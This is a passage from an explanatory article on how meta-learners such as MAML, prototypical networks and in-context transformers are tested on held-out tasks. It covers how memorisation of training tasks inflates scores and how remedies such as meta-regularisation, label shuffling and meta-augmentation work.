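# Evaluating Meta-Learners on Held-Out Tasks: Telling the Ability to Learn from Stored Knowledge

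## What is a meta-learner, and what does its test score measure?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. An ordinary image classifier trains on a single problem, such as telling cats from dogs, and usually needs many labelled pictures. A meta-learner trains on cats against dogs, horses against sheep and hundreds of similar problems. Researchers then test it on animals that appeared in none of them, with perhaps one labelled picture of each. Large language models do something similar when they continue a pattern from a few examples in their input, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, count this as a form of meta-learning.

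A meta-learner's test score is normally its accuracy on new problems, averaged over several hundred or more. Right answers can come from learning during the test or from knowledge stored during training, though people tend to read the score as a measure of learning alone. How well a test separates the two depends on which individual examples and whole problems the testers kept out of training.

### Tasks and episodes

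A *task* is one learning problem, for instance telling five particular kinds of object apart in photographs. An *episode* is one sampled instance of a task, and it has two parts. The *support set* contains the few labelled examples that the system may learn from. The *query set* contains further examples of the same classes, and the system has to predict their labels. An *N-way K-shot* episode has N classes and K support examples of each. (Many papers call these two sets the task's training data and test data, which is easy to confuse with the training and testing of the meta-learner as a whole.)

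*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) both trains and tests its system on episodes, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". If the test gives one example per class, the training episodes should too.

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 5-way 1-shot episodes with 15 queries per class on miniImageNet, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. To build such an episode, the testers draw five classes at random from those reserved for testing, for example robin, meerkat, ferret, catamaran and yawl. They number the classes 1 to 5, and this numbering applies only to that episode. They draw one photograph of each class and label it with its class number, which makes a support set of five. Then they draw 15 other photographs of each class as queries, 75 in all, and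 the system has to assign each one a class number.

Blind guessing gets about 15 of the 75 pictures right, or 20%. A system that can only tell animals from boats gets about 40%. It guesses among three numbers for the 45 animal pictures and between two for the 30 boat pictures, so it gets about 15 right in each group.

Each of the three stages uses a separate pool of classes. Snell and colleagues used 64 classes for *meta-training*, 16 for *meta-validation* (tracking progress and choosing among versions of the system) and 20 for the *meta-test*. The 20 test classes can form 15,504 different 5-way tasks, and each task can produce an enormous number of episodes because the testers can draw different photographs every time.

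The same scheme applies to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track changes from task to task. A few trial runs on the new track replace the support set. Further runs, in which the system no longer adapts, replace the query set, and the reward is the score. Confusingly, reinforcement-learning papers also call each run an episode.

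### Three ways to build a meta-learner

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, here written $\theta$. Ordinary training starts from random weights and takes very many small steps of gradient descent, each of which nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a number measuring how wrong the predictions are. MAML searches for starting weights from which one step, or a few, will be enough. Meta-training repeats the following loop:

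1. Draw a batch of tasks. For each task $i$, compute the loss on its support set at the current starting weights.
2. Take a gradient step of size $\alpha$ to get weights adapted to that task: $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$.
3. Compute the loss of the adapted weights on the task's query set, $L_{Q_i}(\theta'_i)$.
4. Move the *starting* weights so that these query losses would have been lower: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta'_i)$.

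So the test error within each task serves as the training error of the whole procedure. At the meta-test, the system begins every episode from the same starting weights, takes its gradient steps on the support set, and labels the queries.

Finn and colleagues illustrated the method with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the whole curve from a few points on it. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the network trained with MAML got the other half roughly right. It must have learned during meta-training that the curve repeats, because the points could not show that, but it could only have learned the wave's height and shift from the points. Most successes in meta-learning also combine knowledge from meta-training with information from the new task, but the two are rarely this easy to separate.

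Prototypical networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, change no weights at test time. A neural network $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, which one can picture as a point in space. For each class $k$ the method averages the points of that class's support examples to get a prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(x,y)\in S,\; y=k} f(x)$$

The method assigns a query to the class with the nearest prototype. More exactly, the probability of class $k$ is proportional to $\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))$, where $d$ is the squared distance. With a single example per class, the prototype is that example, and the method amounts to finding the nearest neighbour. Meta-training adjusts only $f$, so that it maps images of the same class close together even when the class is new. Snell and colleagues found that training on harder episodes than the test would contain helped. They trained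 on 30 classes at a time for a 5-way 1-shot test, which suggests that training conditions need not match test conditions exactly.

The third kind of meta-learner is a sequence model that learns *in context*, which means that it takes the examples as part of its input and answers without any change to its weights. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which each position of a sequence can draw on the others. They fed it a row of images, each accompanied by the label of the image before it, and trained it to predict the label of the current image. Each row therefore trained it to predict with no examples, with one, with two and so on. At the meta-test, the researchers run the network on a new row.

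Language models developed in-context learning even though nobody sorted their training text into episodes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, described ordinary text prediction as the outer loop of meta-learning and in-context learning as the inner loop. A footnote left open whether the model learns a new task from its examples or recognises a pattern it saw in training.

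*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) distinguishes meta-learners whose learning rule was written by a person from sequence models, where nobody wrote the rule. In MAML, the written rule is gradient descent, and meta-training supplies a good starting point for it. Comparing a query with stored neighbours is also a written rule. In a sequence model, whatever procedure turns examples into predictions is somewhere in the trained weights, and one can study it only through what the model does with different support sets. Gradient descent will learn at least something from most data, including data unlike anything in meta-training. There is no such guarantee for a sequence model, which might not contain a learning procedure at all. Kirsch and colleagues therefore count a mapping from examples and query to prediction as a learning algorithm only if its predictions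 improve as the support set grows.

Such procedures can work on tasks very different from those they were trained on. The transformer that Woerner and colleagues trained only on image tasks also solved text and audio classification tasks in context, but it had help from ready-made encoders, which turned the text and sound into useful features before the transformer received them.

### From one episode to a reported score

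However different the machinery, each of these systems takes a support set $S$ and a query $x$ and returns a label, which one can write $h_\theta(x; S)$. The accuracy on episode $e$ is the fraction of its queries that the system labels correctly:

$$a_e = \frac{1}{|Q_e|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q_e} \mathbf{1}\left[h_\theta(x; S_e) = y\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above $|Q_e| = 75$, so 48 correct answers give $a_e = 0.64$. The reported score is the mean over $E$ meta-test episodes:

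$$\bar a = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} a_e$$

Accuracy on a single episode is a poor estimate of a system's average accuracy. Even if a system guesses at random, its accuracy over 75 independent guesses has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Episodes also vary in difficulty, since three animals and two boats are easier to tell apart than five breeds of dog. Snell and colleagues therefore averaged over 600 episodes on miniImageNet, or 45,000 predictions, and reported a confidence interval, a range that indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of episodes.

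Prototypical networks scored 49.42% on 5-way 1-shot classification, and MAML scored 48.70% on the same benchmark. The scores differ by less than one percentage point, even though MAML updates its weights for every episode and prototypical networks keep theirs fixed. These 2017 results are no longer strong, but they show that $\bar a$ measures only how often the system answers correctly and doesn't show how it reached those answers.

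### Where the right answers come from

A system can answer a query correctly because it learned something from the support set, because the features it learned in meta-training made the problem easy, or because it had already stored the answer.

Good features account for more of the typical score than newcomers expect. In 2016 Vinyals and colleagues compared several systems on 5-way 1-shot episodes from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Matching each query to the most similar support drawing, pixel by pixel, scored 41.7% with no training. Matching with features from an ordinary classifier, trained on other characters but never on episodes, scored 80.0%. Matching networks, in which the support examples vote according to their similarity to the query, scored 98.1%. Chance is 20%, so the classifier's features gained 60 of the 78 points by which matching networks beat chance,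 without any training in few-shot learning. On miniImageNet the same three methods scored 23.0%, 36.6% and 41.2%, and the best variant of matching networks scored 46.6%.

These differences are not separate shares of a total. The ordinary classifier's features would have been useless without the five labelled drawings to match a query against, and the drawings were worth much less without the features.

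Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, tested three standard few-shot architectures, including prototypical networks, without any earlier training, so that each network had only the episode's own support set to train on. Compared with that baseline, training beforehand on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over eight datasets, and training beforehand on entirely different datasets raised it by 23.75 points. The gain depends heavily on the dataset. On miniImageNet, training on other classes from the same dataset added only 9.97 points. The experimenters also shrank every image to 40 by 40 pixels, so their numbers do not transfer directly to published benchmark scores. Still, the whole gain comes from weights that were in place before the episode began. Prototypical networks use the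 same learning rule, average and compare, before and after training, so their improvement must lie in the features.

Recalled answers are easiest to spot in language models. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 trivia questions from TriviaQA without any documents to consult. It got 64.3% right with no examples in its input, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit. An example hardly ever contains the answer to a different question, but it can show what form an answer should take, which may well explain the extra seven points. Although the 71.2% is called a "few-shot" score, almost all of it measures what the model had already stored.

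### New examples and new tasks

In ordinary machine learning, the standard guard against recall is to score a system on examples it never trained on. This is not enough for a meta-learner. Suppose engineers meta-train two networks on a fixed collection of classes, each of which keeps the same label throughout, and hold back some photographs of every class. The first network compares each query with the support set. The second ignores the support set because it has stored what a robin looks like and which label robins carry, a failure known as memorisation. Both networks do well on the held-back photographs. The usual check for overfitting misses the second network's failure because that network has learned to recognise robins in general rather than memorised particular photographs. Only a test on new classes reveals the difference, since the first network can still compare queries with the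 support set while the second has no label to recall. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes memorisation in meta-learning from ordinary overfitting on these grounds, because the model may handle new examples of its training tasks and still fail on new tasks.

A meta-learner therefore has to generalise at two levels, from support examples to queries within a task, and from the training tasks to new ones. Hoppmann and Scholz, who complain that the field usually leaves its performance measures informal, define a quantity for each. In slightly simplified form, let $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ be the query loss minus the support loss after the system has adapted to a task, averaged over a set of tasks. This is the gap within tasks. The gap between tasks is then

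$$\mathcal{L}_{gen}^{meta} = \mathcal{L}_{gen}^{test} - \mathcal{L}_{gen}^{train}$$

where the first term averages over meta-test tasks and the second over meta-training tasks. A large value means that the system turns support examples into good predictions on the tasks it trained on and does so much less well on new ones, which Hoppmann and Scholz call meta-overfitting.

The invented example below shows something the definition misses. Its figures are average losses on 5-way tasks, where assigning equal probability to all five labels gives a loss of about 1.6.

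| System | Training tasks: support, query | Test tasks: support, query | $\mathcal{L}_{gen}^{meta}$ | Test query loss minus training query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that overfits its training tasks | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pure memoriser | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

A system that ignores the support set performs equally well on support examples and queries. Its gap within tasks is therefore about zero everywhere, and so is the difference between the gaps, even though it fails on every new task. The last column compares query losses directly and ranks the two systems correctly. For accuracy, the equivalent is the mean $\bar a$ over episodes from meta-training tasks minus the mean over episodes from meta-test tasks, and this is the safer measure. In reinforcement learning, even this comparison needs care because rewards on different tasks may not share a scale.

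A system tested on new tasks can't rely on the answers it stored for old ones, but it can still use the features it stored. A good score on new tasks doesn't by itself show that the system learned anything during the episode. For this reason, Kirsch and colleagues treat learning and generalising as separate dimensions, and their scheme includes a system that performs well on unseen tasks before it has received a single example.

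## How can a meta-learner succeed in training without learning to learn?

Meta-training rewards a system for answering queries correctly, however it arrives at the answers. If the queries alone contain enough clues, the system can reach a very low training loss by memorisation, ignoring every support set. Yin and colleagues' main example of this failure is about the angles of objects on a table.

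### Fifty objects with stored reference poses

In this example, each task is one object, such as a particular sofa or aeroplane. The inputs are greyscale pictures of the object at random angles, and the label is the angle between the object's orientation in the picture and its reference pose, the orientation that counts as zero. Each object has its own reference pose, which an unlabelled picture doesn't reveal. The meta-learner therefore needs the labelled pictures in the support set to predict how far an unfamiliar sofa has turned.

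The researchers rendered 100 pictures of each of 65 objects from ten categories, and used 50 objects for meta-training and 15 for the meta-test. Each episode had 15 support pictures and 15 queries. A network can solve the training episodes by working out the reference pose from the support pictures and measuring the query's angle relative to it. But with only 50 objects, it can also ignore the support pictures, recognise the object in the query, retrieve that object's reference pose from its weights, and compute the angle. Retrieval can't work on the 15 test objects because the weights contain no reference poses for them.

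Yin and colleagues also imagine a system that suggests prescriptions to doctors. Each patient is a task, the patient's past responses to drugs are the support set, and the current symptoms are the query. Such a system might learn to recognise the patients in its training data and prescribe accurately for them without using their histories. It would still get some prescriptions right for a new patient, since symptoms help predict which drug to give, but it would do no better than an ordinary classifier trained on everyone's pooled records. A meta-learner can therefore score fairly well on new tasks even if it has only memorised its training tasks.

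### What complete memorisation means

The formal definition of complete memorisation is

$$I(\hat y^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

Here $x^*$ is a query, $\hat y^*$ is the system's prediction for it, $\mathcal{D}$ is the support set, and $\theta$ are the meta-trained weights. The conditional mutual information $I(A; B \mid C)$ is the average number of bits of information that $B$ gives about $A$ when we already know $C$. So once we know the query and the weights, the support set gives no further information about the prediction, and replacing it with any other support set would leave the prediction unchanged.

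The hat on $\hat y^*$ matters, because the definition is about the system's predictions and not about the correct answers. Ignoring the support set does no harm if the query determines the answer in new tasks as well. The harm comes when

$$I(y^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*) \gg I(\hat y^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer. The support set then contains much more information about the right answers than the system uses, as happens with the 15 new objects.

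A network that memorises has stored a correct function for each task rather than the labels of particular examples, so ordinary regularisation, the usual cure for overfitting, doesn't carry over. It limits the complexity of the whole network, but a meta-learner may need a complex way of using its support set. Only the part that works without the support set should stay simple.

Memorisation works differently in different methods. In MAML, which adapts its starting weights by gradient descent, the starting weights already solve every training task, so the gradient steps have almost nothing to correct. On a new task the steps change the weights, but from a poor starting point. Yin and colleagues also tested conditional neural processes (CNPs), in which one network condenses the support set into a list of numbers and another predicts from that list and the query. If the second network has learned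 to predict from the query alone, the support set cannot affect its predictions.

### How much damage it does

The simplest experiment used sine waves that differed only in height. Besides the usual support points on the curve, the network received a code for the height, which could take 20 values in training. The code made the support points redundant. In the meta-test, the heights came from the whole range between 0.1 and 4, and the code was random. MAML and the CNP both solved the problem easily without the code. With it, MAML's mean squared error was 0.46 in one version of the experiment and 0.13 in another. A remedy called meta-regularisation reduced these errors to 0.16 and 0.06, and reduced the CNP's from 0.91 and 0.92 to 0.11 and 0.09. The test is harsh because a random code misleads a network that relies on it, whereas real clues might only be missing.

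In the pose experiment, angles were measured on a scale from 0 to 10. If the angles were evenly spread, always answering 5 would give a mean squared error of about 8.3. On new objects, the CNP did no better than this, with an error of 8.48, while MAML's error was 5.39. Meta-regularisation reduced the errors to 2.89 for the CNP and 2.26 for MAML. This is a large improvement, but the predictions were still imprecise. If the scale covers a full turn, an error of 2.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about 54 degrees.

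Weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting that pulls all the weights towards zero, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86. A more elaborate method that puts a probability distribution over all the weights brought it to 7.73. Yin and colleagues also found that the networks that memorised had lower training error than those that used the support set, so anyone who picks the network with the lowest training error will tend to pick a memoriser.

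For classification, the researchers changed how class numbers are assigned in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Characters normally get new class numbers in each episode. The researchers instead gave each of the 1,200 training characters a fixed number from 1 to 20, so that 60 characters shared each number, and every episode contained one character per number. A single 20-class classifier can solve all such episodes. On its training tasks, MAML answered 99.2% of queries correctly before adapting to any support example. On new characters, it scored 7.8% in the 20-way 1-shot test, where chance is 5%, and meta-regularisation raised this to 83.3%.

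With five examples per character, MAML averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.9 percentage points between training runs. The same training procedure evidently led to memorisation in some runs and learning in others. On miniImageNet with fixed labels, meta-regularisation raised MAML's 5-way 1-shot score from 26.3% to 43.6%. A nearest-neighbour baseline, which simply compares images, scored 41.1%, so most of the gain only brought MAML up to the level of that baseline.

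Fixed labels don't make memorisation inevitable. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, trained MAML on fixed-label Omniglot with five classes per episode, and it still reached 98.1% on new characters. They attributed this to sufficient training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Yin and colleagues also trained on 1,200 characters. The two experiments differed in the number of classes and in how they formed the tasks. Rajendran and colleagues also kept the version of the network that did best on validation characters, which may have let them stop before the network came to rely on memorisation.

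### Mutually exclusive tasks

Tasks are *mutually exclusive* if no single fixed function can solve them all. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of one task in which dogs are labeled 0 and cats 1, and another in which the labels are swapped. The correct label for a picture of a dog depends on the task, so a system needs the support set to identify the task.

Few-shot image benchmarks normally shuffle the labels so that memorising them doesn't lower the training loss. They assign class numbers at random in each episode, so over many episodes robins get every number equally often. In a 5-way episode, a network that ignores the support set therefore scores 20% on average, however well it recognises robins.

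The usual protocol both shuffles the numbers and draws new combinations of classes. Rajendran and colleagues separated these effects by comparing three conditions. In the first, they divided the classes into fixed groups and never changed the numbering. In the second, they kept the groups but shuffled the numbers within each group. The third was the usual protocol. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new classes, with one support example per class. D'Claw is a small set of photographs of objects in a robot's claw, which the system must sort into correctly and incorrectly oriented, so chance is 50%, compared with 20% in the other rows.

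| Method and data | Fixed groups, fixed numbers | Fixed groups, shuffled numbers | New groups, shuffled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, Omniglot | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| MAML, miniImageNet | 30.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Prototypical networks, miniImageNet | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Matching networks, miniImageNet | 33.8 | 33.8 | 39.8 |
| MAML, D'Claw | 72.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 |

For MAML on miniImageNet, shuffling the class numbers accounts for 12.5 of the 15.8 points gained. It makes no difference for prototypical and matching networks, because both take their labels from similar support examples. They therefore can't memorise labels in the way MAML does, so the five or six points they lose with fixed groups must come from the smaller variety of class combinations. Rajendran and colleagues instead present this loss as a sign that the problem is general.

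Shuffling works only when the labels are arbitrary. Calling a robin "class 3" in one episode and "class 5" in the next does no harm. But randomly swapping the names of two drugs would destroy the connection between symptoms and treatment, which the prescription system should carry over from one patient to another. Predicting a quantity such as an angle poses a different problem, because there is no short list of labels to shuffle.

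### Penalising stored information

Meta-regularisation is meant for such cases. A network that memorises has to store 50 reference poses, which it wouldn't need to do if it worked out each pose from the support set. Yin and colleagues therefore tried two versions of a penalty, added to the training loss, on information that reaches the prediction by any route other than the support set.

The first version puts the penalty on the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a query. The query goes through a noisy intermediate layer $z^*$, and the penalty grows with the amount of information about the query that gets through:

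$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z^* \mid x^*, \theta)\,\|\,r(z^*)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $r$ is a fixed reference distribution that does not depend on the query, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The second version puts it on the weights. Each penalised weight becomes a bell curve with its own mean and spread, from which training draws a value at every step. The penalty is

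$$\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta; \theta_\mu, \theta_\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

which is small when the weights stay close to random noise around zero. Storing a fact precisely requires a weight with a narrow spread, often far from zero, and that makes the penalty larger. In MAML the penalty covers the layers that turn the picture into features and spares the layers that adapt to each task, so the part of the network that processes the support set can be as complex as it needs to be.

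Penalising the weights proved more reliable than penalising the activations. With the penalty on activations, the network can recognise the object and compute the angle before the noisy layer, then send only the angle through it. One angle takes few bits, so the penalty is small even though the weights in front of the layer contain all 50 reference poses. A penalty on the weights is larger when they store these poses. In the pose experiment, the activation version memorised at some learning rates (training step sizes) but not others, while the weight version used the support set at every learning rate tried.

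The strength $\beta$ still needs tuning. If it is too low, the network memorises, and if it is too high, the weights can't hold enough information to interpret the images. On ordinary Omniglot, where shuffled labels already prevent memorisation, a small $\beta$ slightly improved MAML, so the penalty needn't hurt performance when it isn't needed.

Yin and colleagues support the weight version with a bound on the error to expect on new tasks. Let $n$ be the number of training tasks and $m$ the number of queries in each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

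$$\mathrm{er} \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(m-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{KL} + \log\frac{n(m+1)}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathrm{er}$ is the expected error on new tasks, $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}$ is the average error on the training tasks, and $D_{KL}$ is the distance of the weights from a distribution fixed before training. The proof bounds two gaps separately and adds them: the gap between the sampled queries and all possible queries of a task, and the gap between the sampled tasks and all possible tasks. A low training error is thus worth less if the weights had to store a lot to achieve it.

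The bound guarantees almost nothing for the pose experiment. With 50 tasks, 15 queries each and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is already 0.90 when $D_{KL}$ is zero, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The bound does give a reason for the form of the penalty, since minimizing the bound's right-hand side leads to nearly the same training objective. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) continues this line of theory, deriving bounds based on mutual information that cover MAML with separate support and query data.

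The pose result is less secure than it looks. Rajendran and colleagues could not reproduce the error of 2.26, even with the published code and with settings that Yin and colleagues suggested by email, though they acknowledge that some other setting may have been wrong. They also found that removing weight decay from the MAML baseline lowered its error from 5.39 to 3.74, so about half of the published difference between MAML and the remedy came from a weak baseline. These problems don't affect the fixed-label Omniglot result, where the difference was far larger.

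Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, observe that a memorising MAML ends up with almost the same weights for every task. To discourage memorisation, they reward the network for ending up with different weights, in proportion to how different the tasks are. For networks that summarise the support set, they reward differences between the summaries. On fixed-label Omniglot, they report a gain in accuracy of about 36%, both for a summarising network in 5-way episodes and for MAML in 20-way episodes. The weakness is that different summaries don't guarantee different predictions, because a later part of the network could still ignore them.

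Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, add random noise to the gradient steps to try to steer training away from a memorising solution. They report 82.36% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, but this is weak evidence that the noise helps. Their figures for plain MAML exactly match those of Yin and colleagues, which suggests that they copied the baselines and ran only their own method. The noise had a standard deviation of around one ten-millionth, which seems too small to explain a rise from 7.8% to 82.36%. Their table also gives 82.36% for D'Claw, while their text gives 73.1%.

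### Randomising the targets

Rajendran and colleagues looked for a way to extend label shuffling to problems such as pose prediction, and describe the method as a form of data augmentation. Ordinary augmentation turns one example into several by rotating or cropping a picture and keeping its label. In *meta-augmentation*, the label changes but the picture doesn't, so one task becomes several.

The change has to be the same throughout an episode. Rajendran and colleagues compare it to encryption. A random key $\epsilon$ alters all the labels in the support and query sets, and the system can recover the key only from the support examples and their altered labels. For poses, the key is a random angle added to every label in the episode, which amounts to giving the object a new reference pose, so a stored pose is usually wrong. Rotating the pictures in an ordinary classification task would not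 make the stored labels wrong, because a rotated robin is still a robin.

One can measure how much the support set must now contribute. The conditional entropy $\mathcal{H}(Y \mid X)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that remain once the input is known. If each altered label $Y'$ could have come from only one combination of key and original label, then

$$\mathcal{H}(Y' \mid X) = \mathcal{H}(Y \mid X) + \mathcal{H}(\epsilon)$$

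For instance, four equally likely shifts add two bits of uncertainty that stored knowledge can't remove. Class shuffling doesn't meet the condition, because many renumberings give a robin the same number, but it also raises the uncertainty. In a 5-way episode, a label that was certain becomes one of five equally likely numbers, which adds about 2.3 bits.

On pose prediction, this kind of augmentation reduced the error of MAML without weight decay from 3.74 to 2.34, close to the figure Yin and colleagues reported for their penalty. More randomness did not always help. When Rajendran and colleagues drew the shift from a continuous range, MAML no longer fitted even its training tasks well, so they had to limit the shift to a few fixed values. Plain MAML did best with two values and meta-regularised MAML with four. Augmentation and the information penalty worked well together for the CNP, but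 MAML's best result came from augmentation with random weights and the penalty switched off.

Randomising targets works for poses because the reference pose is arbitrary, so shifting it gives a task that could equally have occurred. Adding a random amount to every drug dose would give tasks that match no real patient. Meta-augmentation therefore extends label shuffling to numerical targets, but like label shuffling it can randomise only conventions, so it doesn't solve the prescription problem.

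How much randomness is needed depends on how well a network can do by memorisation alone. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) describes an artificial task that makes this easy to calculate. A fixed set of points carries fixed labels, plus or minus one. The input shows some of the points with their labels, each label flipped with probability $\epsilon$, and the network must give the label shown for one of them, flipped or not. A network that has simply stored the original labels is right with probability $1-\epsilon$. If one label in a hundred is flipped, it scores 99% and could gain only one more percentage point by using the labels in its input. If half are flipped, the stored labels are no better than guessing.

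### Learner overfitting

A system can also use its support sets throughout training and still fail on new tasks. Rajendran and colleagues call this *learner overfitting*, and Hoppmann and Scholz call it meta-overfitting. For instance, a network might learn to match pictures by details that separate the training classes well but don't help separate new ones. This is closer to ordinary overfitting, except that the system overfits to training tasks rather than individual examples.

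The same training setup can produce either failure. Rajendran and colleagues show two MAML runs on miniImageNet, with fixed groups and labels, that differed only in their random seed. One run memorised the training tasks and did well on them even before adapting. The other improved markedly when it adapted to a training task, so it was using the support set, yet it did poorly on validation tasks. Someone who saw only a low test score for each run could not have told the two failures apart.

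Mutually exclusive tasks prevent memorisation but not learner overfitting. Preventing learner overfitting requires more varied tasks, which is probably why drawing new groups of classes helped prototypical networks and shuffling the numbers did not. Tasks can also vary in form. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) reports that meta-learners improved when the number of classes changed from episode to episode, between 5 and 20 on Omniglot and between 5 and 10 on miniImageNet. Meta-augmentation works against both memorisation and learner overfitting because each new key also creates a new task, but it can't make up for test tasks that differ greatly from all the training tasks.

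### Remedies in current use

The recent in-context learners described here, most of which work on tables and time series, change the training data or the network design and don't penalise stored information.

One approach is to build the network so that the numbering of the classes doesn't matter, as in prototypical networks. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) does this for TabPFN, a transformer that learns in context from the labelled rows of a table. Renumbering the classes in the support set renumbers the predictions in the same way, so training doesn't have to teach this by shuffling the labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested an output stage with the same property and found that the model still trained well under this restriction. As *Two Is Enough* (2026) describes it, a related model, TabICLv2, compares each query with the classes present in its input, so training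 has to teach it how to compare rather than which of ten classes to recognise.

Shuffling can also take place at test time. In *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification*, Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026) run their classifier several times on the same data, each time shifting all the support labels by a different number of places. They translate the predictions back to the original labels and average them. If the classifier ignored the support labels and always favoured class 3, its prediction would translate back to a different original class each time, and all classes would tie over a full cycle of shifts. The classifier could have stored labels, because one component of its main version had trained on the training portions of the same 128 datasets used for testing. Averaging cancels the benefit of stored labels, but it doesn't teach a network to use its support set if training has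 failed to do so.

TabDPT, a transformer for tables, comes closest to meta-augmentation. Ma, Thomas and colleagues (2024, *TabDPT*) trained it on 123 real tables, most with a single column meant for prediction. At each training step they chose a random column as the target, and they shuffled and dropped some of the others. A table of patients might be used to predict diagnosis at one step and age at the next. With only the original targets, the model began to overfit after about 50 passes through the data, whereas with random targets it kept improving until about 500. In January 2026 TabDPT ranked third on TabArena, a public leaderboard for such models. The experiment doesn't show whether random targets helped by preventing memorisation or by supplying more varied tasks, since they do both.

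Designers can also scramble the inputs. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains a transformer to estimate how likely a prediction is to be correct. In some experiments, the transformer received each sentence as a list of 128 numbers. During training, the order of these numbers changed from one input sequence to the next but was the same for all sentences within a sequence. The transformer could still measure how similar two sentences were, but it could not learn what any position in the list meant. Even with the scrambling, its estimates were slightly better when it did not receive the lists. In reinforcement learning, *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random projections to mix the numbers that describe an agent's observations and actions, and tests the agent on a type of environment absent from training.

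The most common precaution is to keep drawing new support and query sets. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (Capano and Böhler, 2026) shows what can happen without it. They further trained an existing table model, ConTextTab, on one table at a time, using the same support rows and queries for up to 500 passes. They then tested whether the model had stored the labels of individual rows, which is a narrower kind of memorisation than storing a whole task. For each row, they built a support set containing only copies of that row, one with each possible label. Such a support set gives no hint of which label is true, so a preference for the true label suggests that the model is drawing on its weights. To rule out rows whose labels were simply easy to predict, they compared the results with those of the model before the extra training.

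Capano and Böhler found moderate signs of stored labels on 8 of 10 tables. A row from the training data got a higher memorisation score than an unused row at most 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training with 512 queries per step instead of 50 cut the share of runs with a detectable signal from 12.0% to 1.8%. Where the model could deduce the target from the support rows, they detected no stored labels. When they trained on several tables together and drew new support and query rows each time, with 512 queries per step, the number of tables with a signal fell from five to one. That signal appeared only at the tenth pass through the data, whereas models of this kind normally train for two to five passes.

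## Why must the test classes be new, and what did Omniglot's splits show?

A *disjoint class split*, in which no test class appears in meta-training, stops a system from scoring well by recalling stored labels. The system can still use stored features, such as detectors for loops and crossings in handwriting, and knowledge of what kinds of differences separate classes. Someone who has seen many alphabets knows that a letter stays the same when it is larger, shakier or slightly slanted, but that an extra dot may make it a different letter. A single drawing of a new letter can't show this, so a learner must already know it.

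Test material can be new to different degrees. In *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods*, Hlynsson, Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2019) gave their networks three 16-way 1-shot tests. The first used the same drawings as training, the second used new drawings of the same characters, and the third used characters from alphabets not seen in training. Only the third test rules out recall of a character. They did not test new characters from familiar alphabets, a case that matters below.

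Knowing the old classes well doesn't always help a network with new ones. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) compared several sets of features on 5-way 1-shot episodes of new handwritten characters, matching each query to the nearest support drawing. A network with random weights reached 59.6%, while the same kind of network trained to name the old characters reached only 52.5%. The trained network had just two labelled drawings of each character to learn from, which probably explains why it scored so far below the 80.0% that Vinyals and colleagues got from a classifier's features. The training might well have looked successful if the test had used old classes.

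### How Omniglot came about

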